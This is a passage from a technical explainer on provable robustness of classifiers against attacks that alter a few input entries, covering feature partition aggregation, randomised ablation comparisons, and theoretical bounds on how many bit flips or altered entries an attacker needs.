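*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) replaces the random samples with a fixed division of the input. Its method, feature partition aggregation, splits the entries into separate blocks and trains one model on each block. Each model casts one vote, and the class with the most votes wins. Because the blocks don't overlap, one changed entry can affect only one vote.

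If that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, the gap between them shrinks by two. The result therefore stays the same if an attacker changes no more entries than half the gap, rounded down. If a tie would go to the runner-up, the gap must be reduced by one before it is halved.

A 30-value window could be divided among 15 models, each with two daily price changes. The table shows the certificates for different votes.

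| Votes for "buy" | Votes for "sell" | Gap | Entries an attacker can change safely for the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 13 | 2 | 11 | 5 |

If the vote is ten to five for "buy", two altered entries can at worst make it eight to seven, so the answer is still "buy". A third could reverse it. The guarantee for two entries holds whether a value changes by $10 or $10,000, and checking it takes only 15 runs of small models.

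Falsifying one price in the original record changes two of these entries, so a certificate for two entries always covers it. If each model receives two neighbouring days, both altered entries sometimes reach the same model and affect only one vote.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's guarantee also applies when an attacker corrupts the same features in the training data. This is less useful for overlapping windows, because one false daily change in the training record can affect all 15 models. The certificates above cover only tampering with the window at prediction time.

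The main drawback is that no model can learn a pattern that involves entries from different blocks. If a price rise matters only when it follows a fall two weeks earlier, a model that sees only one of the two days can't learn this. For images, Hammoudeh and Lowd spread each model's pixels evenly across the picture, which gives every model a coarse view of the whole object. They certified up to 15.6 percentage points more CIFAR-10 images this way than with random blocks.

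They compared their method with an improved version of randomised ablation on two image datasets and two sets of tabular data:

| Data | Entries | Ablation: median certificate and accuracy | Partition: median certificate and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 10 entries, 64.7% | 13 entries, 62.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 10 entries, 93.1% | 12 entries, 87.2% |
| Weather | 128 | 1 entry, 75.2% | 4 entries, 76.1% |
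| House prices | 352 | 1 entry, 67.2% | 3 entries, 65.5% |

The two image results in the last column use run-off voting, in which every model votes again between the two leading classes. Models that first voted for other classes therefore also help decide between these two.

The accuracies in the table aren't directly comparable because the certificates differ in size. When Hammoudeh and Lowd set both methods to a median certificate of ten pixels on CIFAR-10, partition was 75.0% accurate and ablation 64.7%. On the tabular data, they used decision trees for partition and linear models for ablation, which explains part of the difference. Partition still did better when they restricted it to linear models.

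Partition's certificates also have no sampling error, because the set of models is fixed. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took about 0.007 seconds with 115 models and 5.4 seconds with ablation, which ran its network 100,000 times. Training the 115 models took about ten times as long as training the ablation network.

The weather and house-price tasks predict numbers instead of classes, which makes them relevant to forecasting. The final prediction is the median of the models' predictions, and a weather certificate guarantees that it stays within 3°C of the true temperature. Suppose 21 models make forecasts and 15 of them are within 3°C. An attacker who changes four entries can push at most four of those forecasts out of that range, leaving 11 within it. Those 11 are still a majority, so the median must also be within 3°C.

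Ablation and partition work with much larger networks than exact verifiers can handle, but their certificates cover only the new classifier they build, not an ordinary network trained on the same images.

### Theoretical limits on the number of changes

Verifiers and certified classifiers give results for individual inputs. Theorists have also studied how many entries an attacker must change for whole classes of problems, but only under strong assumptions about the data.

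In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018), Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody assume that every input is a string of n bits and all strings are equally likely. They count an attack as successful only if the classifier's answer is wrong for the altered string. They prove that if a classifier is wrong on 1% of strings and n is large, an attacker who can flip about 1.17√n bits can turn at least half of all strings into errors. For a string of 1,024 bits, that is about 37 flips.

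The bound comes from the classifier whose errors are hardest to reach by flipping bits. One such classifier errs only on strings with 549 or more ones, about 1.1% of all 1,024-bit strings. A typical string has 512 ones, so an attacker must flip 37 zeros to cause an error. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, which limits how small a set's boundary can be. It shows that errors clustered this way have the fewest close neighbours, so no other arrangement of the same number of errors leaves more strings far from an error.

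Flipping one bit raises this classifier's error rate only from about 1.1% to 1.3%, because the attack works only on strings with exactly 548 ones.

If the errors are arranged differently, one flip is enough to reach an error from any correctly classified string. A Hamming code is a set of strings chosen so that every string outside the set is exactly one flip away from a string in it. For strings of 1,023 bits, the code contains about 0.1% of all strings. A classifier that was wrong only on the code would be 99.9% accurate, yet one flip could make it misclassify any string it had classified correctly.

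The theorem therefore gives an upper limit on the number of flips an attacker needs to reach half of all strings. The actual number could be anywhere from one to about 37, depending on where the errors lie. The theorem also assumes that all strings are equally likely, which is not true of photographs because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours.

*Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2021) studies how well a classifier can do when it is designed to withstand attacks that change only a few entries. It assumes two classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions with different, known averages. Entries can take any value, so an attacker can defeat a classifier that relies on an ordinary weighted sum by making one entry extreme enough.

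Their classifier ignores entries that are too easy to exploit and multiplies each of the others by its weight. It then discards the k largest and k smallest products and adds up the rest, where k is the number of entries the attacker can change. Suppose the products are 0.4, 0.6, −0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and a positive total means the correct class. If the attacker changes 0.6 to −50, the ordinary sum falls from 1.6 to −49. With k = 1, the classifier discards −50 and 0.5, and the rest add up to 0.5, which is still positive.

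This truncation works well when many entries each carry a little information. In one example, d entries are equally informative and their total information is fixed. An attack has no effect in the limit if the number of entries it can change grows more slowly than √d, and no classifier can do better than chance if that number grows faster. The sum of the entries naturally varies by an amount of order √d, so a few altered entries change it little once the classifier has discarded the extreme values.

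The result is about the best classifier for an idealised problem with a very large number of entries, and an ordinary network may not perform nearly as well. PointNet's max pooling, for example, keeps extreme values of the kind this classifier discards. The evidence about the class may also be spread unevenly across the entries. A suitable classifier loses almost no accuracy when one of 1,000 equally contributing entries changes, but if a single entry contains all the evidence, an attacker can change it and leave any classifier guessing.
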